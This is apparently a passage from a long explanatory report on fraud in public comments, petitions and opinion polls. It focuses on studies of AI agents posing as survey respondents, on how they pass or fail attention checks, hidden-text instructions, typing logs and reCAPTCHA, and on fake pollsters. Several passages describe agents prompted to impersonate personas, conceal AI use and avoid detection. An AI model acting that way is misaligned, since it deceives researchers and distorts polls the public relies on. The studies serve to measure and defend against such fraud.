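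Both views are reasonable, because the service helps the resident and creates work for the official. Reading 20,000 different emails at two minutes each takes about 670 hours, or 17 weeks for one full-time employee. Reading 20,000 copies of one letter takes two minutes plus the sorting. Agencies can use models too, to group comments by argument and find those that raise a new point. This could make a flood of comments almost harmless for an agency that must answer arguments, since it can answer a thousand rewordings of one objection with a single reply.

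The benefit depends on what the software reports to decision-makers. If it reports that 70 percent of comments raised concerns about cost, it again gives them the head count that the forger was trying to influence. As with Amazon's review summaries, such software may even give fake comments extra weight.

### Petitions

Better text makes little difference to petitions, and language models did not change the earlier estimate of about 20 cents per fake signature. A petition's vulnerability to fake signatures depends almost entirely on how the institution checks identity.

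To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's site, people give a name, an email address and a postcode, and declare that they are British citizens or UK residents. The signature counts only after they click a link in a confirmation email. This is stricter than New Mexico's new system if the department keeps a comment when nobody answers the email, but it proves only that someone controls an inbox. In the earlier example of a campaign 2,000 names short of a debate, the missing names would cost about $400 at 20 cents each.

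Staff remove suspicious signatures from petitions. In 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, a petition for a second referendum gathered more than four million names. Officials deleted about 77,000 as fraudulent. Some 39,000 signatures were listed as coming from Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents. The forgers were careless, and the fraud made no difference because the petition had far more than the 100,000 signatures needed to be considered for a debate. A smaller fraud would matter more to a petition with 99,000 names, which attracts much less scrutiny.

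The European Citizens' Initiative requires more information from signers. Depending on the country, they give an identity document number, or an address and date of birth, or sign with a national electronic identity. When collection ends, the organisers send the signatures to the authorities in each country, who have three months to check them and may use a random sample. This resembles the audit in Southern California, but the authorities can compare entries with official records and don't need signers to reply. An attacker would therefore need the personal details of many real citizens, which a language model cannot guess.

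Signature checks mean that honest organisers have to collect more signatures than the required number. *Stop Destroying Videogames*, a campaign to stop publishers from disabling video games they have sold, needed a million, but its organisers urged supporters to keep signing well past that because they expected rejections. It had about 1.45 million signatures when collection closed in July 2025. National authorities confirmed about 1.29 million, so almost 11 percent failed. A signature can be invalid without being forged, for example because the signer mistyped a document number or signed twice. At that failure rate, a campaign needs about 1.12 million signatures to get a million valid ones.

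## Can AI agents pass as survey respondents?

National authorities can check a petition signature against official records, but a researcher who buys answers from an opt-in panel usually gets no names and has to judge from the answers whether a person gave them. For years this worked fairly well. Careless people and simple bots contradicted themselves, ignored instructions or typed nonsense, and researchers caught many of them with attention checks, which are questions designed to expose such respondents. An AI agent can now answer a whole questionnaire sensibly.

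### Westwood's experiment

An autonomous survey respondent is an AI agent that completes an entire survey without human help. Software controls a web browser and passes the contents of each page to a language model. The model picks an answer, and the software clicks or types it in. A person who asks a chatbot to write one answer is not an autonomous respondent, because that person still reads the questions and decides what to submit.

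*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words that gave no guidance on particular questions. For each run, the software drew a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state, using probabilities based on census estimates. It also gave the model the earlier questions and answers each time, so that later answers would be consistent with them.

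The answers fit the personas. Personas in the lowest income bracket reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those in the highest reported $2,154. Personas over 65 had about three children each but spent no time at children's sports events, because the children would have grown up. The least educated personas misspelled words more than three times as often as college graduates. They also named only 30 percent of US state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5 percent for personas with postgraduate degrees.

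Westwood then ran 300 personas through 20 attention checks from the academic literature. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. He also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution word for word or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7 percent of these tasks, and most of its few attempts came from personas with postgraduate degrees. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, as did seven of the nine other models tested.

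Adding one sentence to the personas' instructions changed their answers. Asked to name America's main military rival, 86.3 percent of the personas said China. That fell to 11.7 percent when they were told never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. Telling them to favour the Republican party raised the Republican candidate's share in a question about the 2028 election from 38.3 to 97.3 percent, and telling them to favour the Democrats cut it to 1 percent. The personas still reported their assigned party, so a pollster who checked the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would have seen nothing wrong.

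An agent can distort a poll even if its owner only wants the reward. Without any partisan instruction, 56.3 percent of the personas preferred the Democratic candidate, an 18-point lead, although Democrats only slightly outnumbered Republicans among them. If such agents made up 5 percent of the sample in a tied race, the Democrat would appear to lead by 0.9 points. According to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026), Westwood said in July that models predict people's favourite colours fairly well but their votes very poorly.

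Agents may also exaggerate the results of experiments. Westwood used an agent to repeat a study of whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. In an earlier replication with people, 50 percent supported striking a non-democracy and 41 percent a democracy. The agent's figures were 57 and 23 percent, and it correctly guessed the study's hypothesis in more than 84 percent of trials. If a tenth of the sample were agents of this kind, the measured gap would rise from 9 points to 11.5. A researcher who had predicted the gap would have little reason to doubt it. In a second study, on attitudes to welfare, the agent added only 3 points to the effect.

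To save time, Westwood had the model generate the answers for the main trials without entering them through a browser. Those trials therefore provide little evidence about checks that record typing or mouse movement, although he also showed the complete system filling in a live survey page. He had no matching sample of people, and does not claim that the agent's answers reproduce those of a real population. The study won a prize from the journal that published it, *PNAS*. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* credits him with defeating every detection method in use, but he did not test them all.

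### How few fakes can change a poll

In a poll of n people, a candidate who leads by a share L has L × n more supporters than the rival. Each fake respondent who backs the rival closes the gap by one, so the number of fakes that erases the lead is

k = L × n

In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 16 fake respondents who all back the trailing side can erase it. The number hardly changes if the fakes replace genuine respondents instead of adding to them. Pollsters weight answers, so each fake may count for somewhat more or less than one person.

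Westwood applied this reasoning to seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, and adding between 10 and 52 fake ones would have changed which candidate was ahead. In a poll of average size, 10 fakes could erase a lead of about 0.6 points, and 52 could erase a lead of about 3.3 points. He estimates that each completed survey costs about five cents in model fees, so 52 would cost $2.60.

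He also calculates that 55 to 97 fakes would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. That range looks too low. It is about 45 higher than the first range, and 45 fakes move the lead in an average poll by 2.8 points, close to the usual margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as large, because a sample with too many supporters of one usually has too few of the other. With 1,600 respondents it is about 4.9 points, so an attacker would need about 78 fakes beyond a tie, which is still a small number.

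Averaging several polls helps only partly. Westwood simulated an attacker who adds just under 30 fake respondents to each of five polls, out of ten polls with 1,500 respondents each. Each of the five polls moves by about 2 points, which is within ordinary sampling error, and the average of all ten moves by about 1 point. In a close race, that can make a small lead look like a tie.

All of this assumes that the fakes are already in the sample. Westwood points out that an attacker would first have to open accounts with the panel and then have them selected for the poll. He thinks polls that recruit from home addresses or random phone numbers are probably immune. If the pollster instead picks respondents at random from an opt-in panel with M active members, erasing a lead L takes about L × M accounts, however many people the poll interviews. On a panel of 100,000 active members, erasing a one-point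 lead takes about 1,000 accounts instead of 16.

The attacker would need fewer accounts if genuine members ignored most invitations. If genuine members accepted one invitation in five and the fakes accepted every one, about 200 fakes would be enough, and the same accounts could distort every later poll from that panel. But the five cents would be small compared with the cost of accounts with a credible history.

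The main objection Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise in *Reply to Westwood* is that completing one questionnaire from a link is different from keeping an account, let alone hundreds, undetected on a panel such as Prolific. Such panels track devices, past behaviour and unusual patterns across many surveys. *PNAS* rejected their letter, and they posted it themselves. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction is sound.

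They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. He published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into live surveys, to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot test the part of his system that a panel would be most likely to notice.

### Twelve checks and 211 people

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a survey containing twelve checks. The researchers gave it to several kinds of agent and to 211 people who took it in person, supervised by research assistants. More than 16 percent of the people failed some of the checks, so those checks would reject many honest respondents. Other checks caught hardly any agents.

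Five checks worked. One analysed typing and flagged answers that appeared unusually quickly or evenly. One asked respondents to do things that most people cannot. Two contained instructions in transparent text, which people cannot see but software reads. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be automated. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed any of the five, while three commercial agents given simple instructions failed at least one in every run.

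The researchers also added advice to Westwood's prompt about the kinds of checks to expect. Agents that worked alone with this prompt still failed every time. When a person helped, one commercial agent got through in a third of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

Finally, they asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The checks caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all the checks and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants were paid $1.

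Zhang and colleagues conclude, correctly at these prices, that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money from surveys. But someone who wants to change a poll does not need to make money, and 52 respondents at $6.23 each cost $324. The slowness matters less, because software can take several surveys at once. The price may also fall. An 80 percent cut, like the one OpenAI made to the price of its Luna model in July, would bring $6.23 down to about $1.25.

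### What a completed survey costs

Much cheaper agents already exist, but they are easier to catch. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. The survey, which 3,242 people had already taken, asked what they associated with artificial intelligence. Three agents used models that anyone can download and ran on the researchers' own computer, two combined a commercial model with free browser software, and four were complete commercial products.

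| Agent | Cost per survey | Check that caught it in all 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three downloadable models | Electricity only | A hidden instruction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with free software | $0.04 | A hidden instruction |
| Browser Use | $0.05 | reCAPTCHA |
| Perplexity Comet | $0.50 | Log of pasted text |
| GPT Agent | $0.50 | Log of pasted text |
| GPT-4o with free software | $0.60 | A hidden instruction |
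| Manus 1.6 Lite | $1.81 | reCAPTCHA |

The survey paid people £0.75, or about a dollar, so every agent except Manus would have made a profit if nobody had checked. The agents' costs exclude the computer and setup time.

No single check caught all nine agents, but the three in the table together caught all 360 runs. The agents failed even though their prompt told them not to paste text and to ignore embedded commands. An agent usually failed a given check either every time or almost never, so adding a different kind of check helps much more than repeating one. The failure rates cover only agents, so they don't show how many honest people the three checks together would reject.

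Rilla and colleagues consider free-text answers the best signal for telling agents from people. They converted each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far the average agent was from the average person. The distance was about 16 for the commercial products and 21 for the downloadable models, far larger than for response times or ratings on a scale. But the formula adds up the differences over all 1,024 numbers, while a rating has only one. A distance of 21 is only about 0.66 standard deviations per number.

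Free text may still be the best way to detect agents, since many small differences can add up to a clear one. But a researcher cannot tell from a difference between averages how many agents she would catch or how many people she would wrongly accuse.

### Reading a respondent's answers together

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie measured those error rates in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), using a benchmark called ASURRE. They took three surveys that people had answered before 2020, so that all the original answers were certainly human, and had language models answer the same surveys. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen AI respondent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person, a measure on which guessing scores 50 percent.

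The best existing text detectors scored between 79 and 93 percent when a model answered each question separately and without a persona, but the best of them averaged 61 percent when an agent imitated one particular person through the whole survey. The imitation test was hard for detectors because the researchers built each persona from a real respondent's answers, which a fraudster would not normally have.

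Wang and colleagues got better results by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. People write a paragraph for one question and two words for the next, and they leave optional questions blank. In a survey about mental health in the technology industry, agents filled in about ten free-text questions where people filled in two. In a survey of PhD students, the shortest answer was typically six words for agents and two for people. A method based on four cues like these raised the score to 75 percent and needed only five known human respondents for comparison.

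At a setting that wrongly flags 5 percent of people, the method caught 27.7 percent of the agents, while the best existing detectors caught 12 percent. If one respondent in twenty were an agent, more than three quarters of the respondents the method flagged would be human. Its score fell to 66 percent when the prompt told agents to skip some questions and write less.

### Watching how the answers arrive

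Other researchers look at behaviour instead of words. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human volunteers. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated the two groups, but the technical details that a browser reveals about itself did little to distinguish them. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing 97 people with three leading models on 30 tasks. One was the Stroop task, in which respondents name the colour a word is printed in. People slow down when the word "red" is printed in blue, and a correct answer alone would not show this delay.

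Picture questions, another common defence, can fail even against models that cannot see images. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, tested three small downloadable models that worked only from the text of a page. In 600 runs the models passed the attention checks, including one that used pictures. They relied on the written descriptions that web pages often attach to images, partly so that software can read them aloud to blind people.

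When the researchers replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy on picture questions fell towards 50 percent, the same as guessing. They then tried three models that could see the page. Two never finished the survey, but the third kept passing the picture check without the descriptions. Removing the descriptions therefore works against the simplest agents, but it also harms blind respondents who need them.

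### Agents that admit to being AI

Commercial agents often revealed themselves without any sophisticated check. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) tested Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on a short survey about drones and privacy, using three versions of the survey and three prompts in 270 runs. Gemini refused all 90 of its runs because the consent form called for genuine human responses. Claude completed 35 and Perplexity 28. When the survey asked whether they had used AI, the agents answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

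In the version that asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times. Perplexity completed seven runs, each time selecting an option saying that it could not guarantee it would comply. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the basic survey. When the prompt only gave them an opinion on technology, Claude and Perplexity each finished nine runs out of ten. When it told them not to get caught, Claude finished three and Perplexity two.

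These results look like the opposite of Westwood's, whose agent always typed 17, but the set-up probably explains the difference. Westwood connected his own software to a model and gave it a detailed persona, while Xu and Malkin used finished products with one-line requests. In the tests by Rilla and colleagues, the three downloadable models never identified themselves as AI, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 40 percent of runs although its prompt told it to protect the persona. Asking about AI use costs a researcher almost nothing and will catch some casual cheats, but it is much less likely to catch an attacker who chooses the model and writes the prompt.

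### How long the checks will last

Of Zhang and colleagues' seven specially built agents, only the one whose designer had seen the survey succeeded. This suggests that keeping a check secret matters more than making it clever, and the researchers therefore advise others to keep changing their checks. But researchers also need to test each check on people, and other scientists need to see it before they can trust the results. Zhang and colleagues have put their own survey materials online, where agent designers can also read them.

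Newer models will also weaken some checks. Many of the agents in these experiments used models from 2025, and more capable models have since replaced them, so the same checks may catch fewer agents today. *CogArena* (2026), a set of ten behavioural experiments that agents take in a browser, should help track which human patterns they can reproduce. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, expect an arms race and doubt that researchers can eliminate AI answers. They think live video sessions offer the strongest verification, but these take far more staff time than an online form and raise privacy concerns.

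How well an imperfect check deters fraud depends on what happens to agents that fail it. Suppose a survey pays w, an agent costs c to run, and a check catches it with probability q. If the check only withholds payment, the agent's owner profits on average as long as q is below 1 − c/w. With Westwood's figures of $1.50 and five cents, the check has to catch about 97 percent of agents to remove the profit. If an agent costs only electricity, the check has to catch nearly all of them.

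A weaker check is much more useful if the panel closes any account that fails it. At the 27.7 percent detection rate that Wang and colleagues measured, an account would complete 2.6 paid surveys on average before it closed and earn about $3.70. Fraud would then be profitable only if a new account cost less than that. But the same check wrongly flags 5 percent of people. If those errors were random, the panel would expel more than half of its honest members within 14 surveys. With the five checks that Zhang and colleagues recommend, which 2.4 percent of people failed, it would take 29 surveys. To close an account safely, a panel therefore needs either several failures or some other evidence that no real person is behind it.

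## How many survey answers are already fake?

Westwood and others have shown that an AI agent can complete a survey, but not how often agents do. Two teams tried to measure this in 2026. One flagged at most 1 percent of respondents on every platform except Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The other found that between 6 and 41 percent failed its tests for AI. Most bad answers still seem to come from people who lie or rush to earn the fee.

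### Two measurements

The low figures come from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits and pays survey takers for researchers. The team recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The study's main test checks the respondent's software environment, and six behavioural signs supplement it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the test correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people.

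Zhang and colleagues ran surveys on seven platforms, using the AI tests they had already tried on people in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives failure rates for three of the platforms: about 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 10 percent on its competitor CloudResearch and 40 percent on MTurk.

| | Gordon and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
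|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 10 | 7 |
| Main test | Software environment | Typing, hidden instructions, near-impossible tasks, reCAPTCHA |
| Known humans wrongly flagged | 0 of 124 | 2.4% of 211 |
| Flagged on MTurk | 11–16% | about 40% |
| Lowest rate on any platform | 1% or less | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues' tests probably catch different things from a check on the software environment. If a person copies a survey question into a chatbot and pastes the reply back, the typing record looks wrong, and the chatbot may follow an instruction the person never saw. The tests can therefore flag a real person who had help. The software check would probably pass that person, because a human is still operating the browser.

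False positives could account for much of the remaining difference on the better platforms. The 2.4 percent false positive rate comes from five failures among 211 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5.4 percent. If it is 2.4 percent and the tests catch every agent, then agents make up (0.06 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or 3.7 percent, of respondents on a platform where 6 percent fail. If it is 5.4 percent, agents make up only 0.6 percent, in line with Gordon's figures. People at home may also fail more often than people under supervision. These adjustments do not explain a failure rate of 40 percent.

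Gordon's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A detector that makes no mistakes on 124 people could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4 percent, so the 1 percent it flagged on most platforms might include no agents. It could also have missed some agents, because the 125 AI surveys in the test came from only five, which each took the survey 25 times: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one that Prolific built. Rilla and colleagues found that runs of the same agent usually get the same result, so the 125 surveys are closer to five independent trials. The team also recruited only participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the number flagged.

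Even on MTurk, Gordon doubts that the flagged respondents were modern AI agents. Their answers were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, like those of the simple scripted bots that have plagued MTurk for years. When his team gave the survey to three chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. This is good evidence that the flagged respondents weren't modern agents, but we can't tell from it whether a competent agent passed the test undetected.

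### What the two sides dispute

Prolific funded Gordon's study. Two of its authors work for the company, a third used to advise it, and the others told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, citing the company's financial stake and the fact that outside researchers cannot use the detector and so cannot verify the results. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who studies survey data integrity and was not involved in the project, called the analysis "rigorous".

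Prolific has a fair reason to keep its detector secret, since checks work better when agent designers haven't seen them. But outsiders could test the detector without seeing its code, by sending their own agents through it and learning only which ones it caught. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, reports 100 percent accuracy in internal testing and promises clients twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected, so the company pays nothing when an agent goes undetected.

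Rothschild, Gordon and colleagues accuse Westwood of confusing three problems: people using a chatbot to help with their answers, agents completing a survey after somebody gives them the link, and agents that stay on a panel and take surveys without human involvement.

They also criticise a later article by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which presented evidence that AI contamination is real and substantial. Rothschild and colleagues say the article omits the questionnaire, the sampling method and the analysis. They also see no sign that Westwood and Frederick used the established methods for discouraging chatbot use, so the share of answers flagged was probably higher than a careful researcher would get.

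Their best argument is still that an agent on a managed panel needs an account with a history. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compares the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. But he and his colleagues also found people buying, selling and renting survey accounts, so a fraudster can pay for an account with a history that a real person has already built. That trade includes MTurk accounts, but accounts on panels with stricter identity checks may be harder to get.

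Litman also told the Association for Psychological Science that no AI agent's behaviour yet looks human and that his company can identify agents almost perfectly. Westwood replies that his agent simulates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Litman has a product to sell, and outsiders cannot test Westwood's scripts.

### People with something to gain

Westwood agrees with his critics that people rushing through surveys for the money are probably the most common source of fraud for now. Gordon's study found that the differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot-assisted answers. Panels that recruit and manage their own members did best, and marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers did worse. The direct panels charged more per answer but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality.

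Litman and his colleagues ran four studies between 2018 and 2023, on MTurk and the survey marketplace Lucid, to find out who was behind the accounts that researchers had taken for bots. Meneses summarises the studies in *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*. When the team showed pictures of objects such as an aubergine to suspicious MTurk respondents, who claimed to live in the United States, 96 percent used the Indian English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one ("eggplant").

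The suspicious respondents also made human mistakes. They guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, an effect called anchoring, and they answered yes much more often than no, perhaps because a yes is more likely to qualify someone for a survey. The researchers also invited suspected bots to video interviews, and all who appeared were people. Many such respondents hide their location and use translation software because they live outside the country being surveyed and may speak little English.

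Bots are a poor explanation for this kind of fraud because human labor is cheap enough. A survey pays the same wherever the respondent really lives, and a dollar buys much more of someone's time in a low-wage country. A check that looks only for software will pass these respondents because they are people.

Researchers can also overestimate fraud by treating every failed check as evidence of a bot. In 2022, the psychologists Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3 percent of the responses they collected on MTurk came from humans. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote a reply, objects that the pair used MTurk without basic quality controls, counted people who never finished, and took failed attention checks as proof of automation. The survey was also long, boring and badly paid. Sulik expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

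Chatbots are making it harder to tell a dishonest person from a machine. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw evidently chatbot-written answers in up to 45 percent of submissions. One included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites research in which up to 24 percent of crowd workers used a language model even though the task asked them not to. Meneses describes a 2025 study by Frederic Traylor in which human readers judged 7.5 percent of MTurk answers about hydrogen energy to be AI-written, compared with 0.8 percent on a managed panel.

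These shares depend heavily on the task, because a chatbot saves far more effort on a paragraph than on a tick box. They also depend on the method, since classifiers, behavioural signs and respondents' own admissions give different estimates. A chatbot-assisted answer may still come from a real member of the target group. A researcher who only needs to count people might accept it, but it is nearly as bad as a fake for one studying how people put their views into words.

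### Pew's test of three screens

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tests how well pollsters can remove bad respondents. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults from an online marketplace between 14 and 19 November 2024, just after the presidential election. Pew turned nobody away. Mercer then worked out whom each of three screening methods would have removed and whether the remaining answers looked better.

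The cheapest method used four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew invented, and 9 percent said they received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Eight percent said they had served on a class of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent of respondents answered yes to at least one question, which counted as a failure.

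The second method was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening system, which asks a few short questions and inspects the respondent's device and location. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one of its checks, and 70 percent of those who failed had given a poor free-text answer. Only 7 percent of the failures involved checks for fraudulent behaviour.

The third method, popular with campaign pollsters, matches respondents to a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered US voters. It discards respondents it cannot match, which removed 64 percent of the sample.

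| | No screen | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Reported 2024 vote | Tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Many of the 15 questions concern uncommon experiences, so almost nobody who answers truthfully would say yes to ten of them. Careless respondents also tend to pick answers near the top, while the order shouldn't matter to attentive ones. On both measures, trap questions and Sentry improved the data, and voter-file matching made it worse.

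Matching failed because it mostly removed honest people. Only 49 percent of respondents agreed to give their name and address. Among those who refused, 3 percent said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. People who care about their privacy were apparently more careful respondents, while some cheats gave details that matched a real voter and may have belonged to someone else. About four in five of the 7,137 people removed had declined to identify themselves. The method also removes honest people who are not registered to vote.

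Each screen for bogus respondents made the estimate of the election result less accurate. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent, close to Trump's actual win of about two points. Mercer's explanation is that the sample contained too many Harris supporters, but bogus respondents hid this by claiming to have voted for the winner. Respondents who said yes to everything favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, the same kind of respondent favoured Joe Biden, who had won, by 34 to 51 points. Before an election there is no winner to name, so a pollster cannot count on the two errors cancelling out.

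The three methods flagged 18, 48 and 64 percent of the same sample, and none of these figures is the true share of fakes. Mercer notes that we cannot directly know how many bogus respondents each method caught or how many genuine ones it wrongly removed. Only about 1 percent of the free-text answers looked AI-written, though subtler ones may have escaped notice. The results therefore mostly reflect opt-in data from before capable agents were common. Such agents could pass the trap questions by answering no.

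### When the false answers become news

Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare things the most. A survey result implying that 10 percent of American adults, about 26 million people, had visited the space station would be obviously false, but less absurd errors can go unnoticed. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an online survey suggesting that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman and others tried to replicate it and found serious problems with the quality of the data.

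A British survey that YouGov conducted for the Bible Society in 2024 appeared to show that church attendance had risen from 8 percent in 2018 to 12 percent. According to Meneses, YouGov later reanalysed the answers and found enough fraud among some groups, particularly younger churchgoers, to affect key findings, including the rise, so the survey was withdrawn. YouGov took responsibility, saying it had not made the best use of its anti-fraud tools.

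If attendance had really stayed at 8 percent and every fake respondent claimed to go to church, fakes making up only 0.04 / 0.92, or about 4.3 percent, of the sample would raise the measured figure to 12 percent. Pew's sample contained a larger share of yes-sayers than that. The British survey set quotas for age and ethnicity and deliberately included extra churchgoers, which gave people who wanted the fee a reason to claim to be whatever the survey was short of. YouGov has not shown how many of the fake respondents used AI, and plans to repeat the study with better checks.

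In both cases, cheats deceived the company collecting the answers. In the fraud prosecuted in New Hampshire, the market research firms themselves sold invented answers. Panel companies' vetting of accounts and histories doesn't protect against a supplier that cheats. Most of that fraud took place before ChatGPT existed. Meneses mentions other criminal operations that produced millions of fabricated responses.

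### Polls without respondents

Someone who wants to change what the public believes about an election can invent a whole survey more cheaply than they can infiltrate a real one. In 2026, two supposed polling companies admitted to inventing surveys.

In August, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published at least three polls, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the race for governor of Nevada and the election for mayor of Los Angeles. Its Wisconsin poll gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley, who won by half a point. Neal Rothschild of Axios writes in *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) that the poll did not stand out because it fitted a general belief that Hong was ahead. The Los Angeles poll had Mayor Karen Bass almost 12 points ahead, and she cited it as evidence of momentum. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights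 danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that the California Post also covered it.

The scheme collapsed when a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to the firm's pollster. Median Strategies called it a "short-term social experiment", and a 21-year-old recent graduate later told The Guardian that he was behind it. The main poll trackers, including The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, had never listed the firm's polls because it did not answer their questions. Mary Radcliffe, who vets polls for FiftyPlusOne, warned in August that a firm that gave plausible answers might have been listed.

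A fake pollster called Wedgewood Polls appeared in June and answered when FiftyPlusOne and The New York Times asked about its staff, methods and funding. The New York Times cited about 15 of its polls between June and October (Greene, 2026, *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*), and Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also used its numbers. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (2026), Radcliffe, Morris and Burton describe receiving two names, one of which belonged to somebody with confirmed experience in polling. Talking Points Memo's *New Developments in the Expanding “Wedgewood” Polling Scandal!* (2026) suggests that a fraudster may have been impersonating real people. If so, the fake pollster borrowed real people's histories, as cheats do when they rent survey accounts.

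*Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) describes how FiftyPlusOne became suspicious of a Mississippi poll by Wedgewood and asked for the raw data. The file matched the state's population surprisingly well for an opt-in sample, so FiftyPlusOne spent $900 to run the same questions through the same sample provider. In FiftyPlusOne's sample, 48 percent of respondents were white, compared with 67 percent in Wedgewood's. The technical records that the provider's software attaches to each answer also followed patterns that were missing from Wedgewood's file. On 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne had asked about these discrepancies, Wedgewood admitted on social media that nearly all its data was invented and called the project an experiment.

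At $900 each, 17 genuine polls of this kind would have cost about $15,300. Wedgewood avoided almost all of that cost. An invented poll also has more effect than a few fake respondents. A 10-point error in one poll moves an average of ten equally weighted polls by one point, while Westwood's simulated attacker needed nearly 150 fake respondents to do the same. An average that gives less weight to new pollsters would move less.

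The harm is hard to measure. Mallory McMorrow, who dropped out of a Democratic primary in Michigan, said a late-June Wedgewood poll showing her in single digits made her fundraising "dry up" and prompted reporters to ask whether she would withdraw (Greenwood 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). Nobody can tell how she would have done without the poll. Talking Points Memo suspects the motive was to shape political stories and profit from betting markets, but has no proof.

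The fake poll numbers also reached people who never looked at a poll tracker. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a monitoring project that put common voter questions to seven AI and search services between July and October. Of about 152,000 answers, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 of the 63 races. Copilot gave 298 of these and Gemini gave 13. None cited Wedgewood's own website, and most cited pages that compile polls. However, the cited pages may not have carried the fake polls. RealClearPolling appears in 261 of the answers, but its parent company says it never listed Wedgewood.

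Real Clear Politics rejected the firm because it had no track record, a makeshift website and no list of staff. That rule worked, but it also keeps out honest new pollsters, who are penalized for being new, as newcomers are in Friedman and Resnick's model. Asking other pollsters for references can also fail. Wedgewood's representatives claimed to have worked for another polling firm, SoCal Strategies, and Talking Points Memo believes that FiftyPlusOne relied partly on SoCal's word. SoCal's website and social media account disappeared two days after Wedgewood confessed. If the same people ran both firms, one fake identity vouched for the other, which is the weakness in vouching that Douceur described.

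No one has shown that Wedgewood used a language model, and people were inventing polls before such models existed. In 2010 the political blog Daily Kos accused its own pollster, Research 2000, of fraud. But Radcliffe and her colleagues believe that AI tools have made convincing documentation easier to fake. FiftyPlusOne now plans to meet new pollsters in person or by video call, and may examine their raw data before listing them.

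## Which identity checks still separate people from machines?

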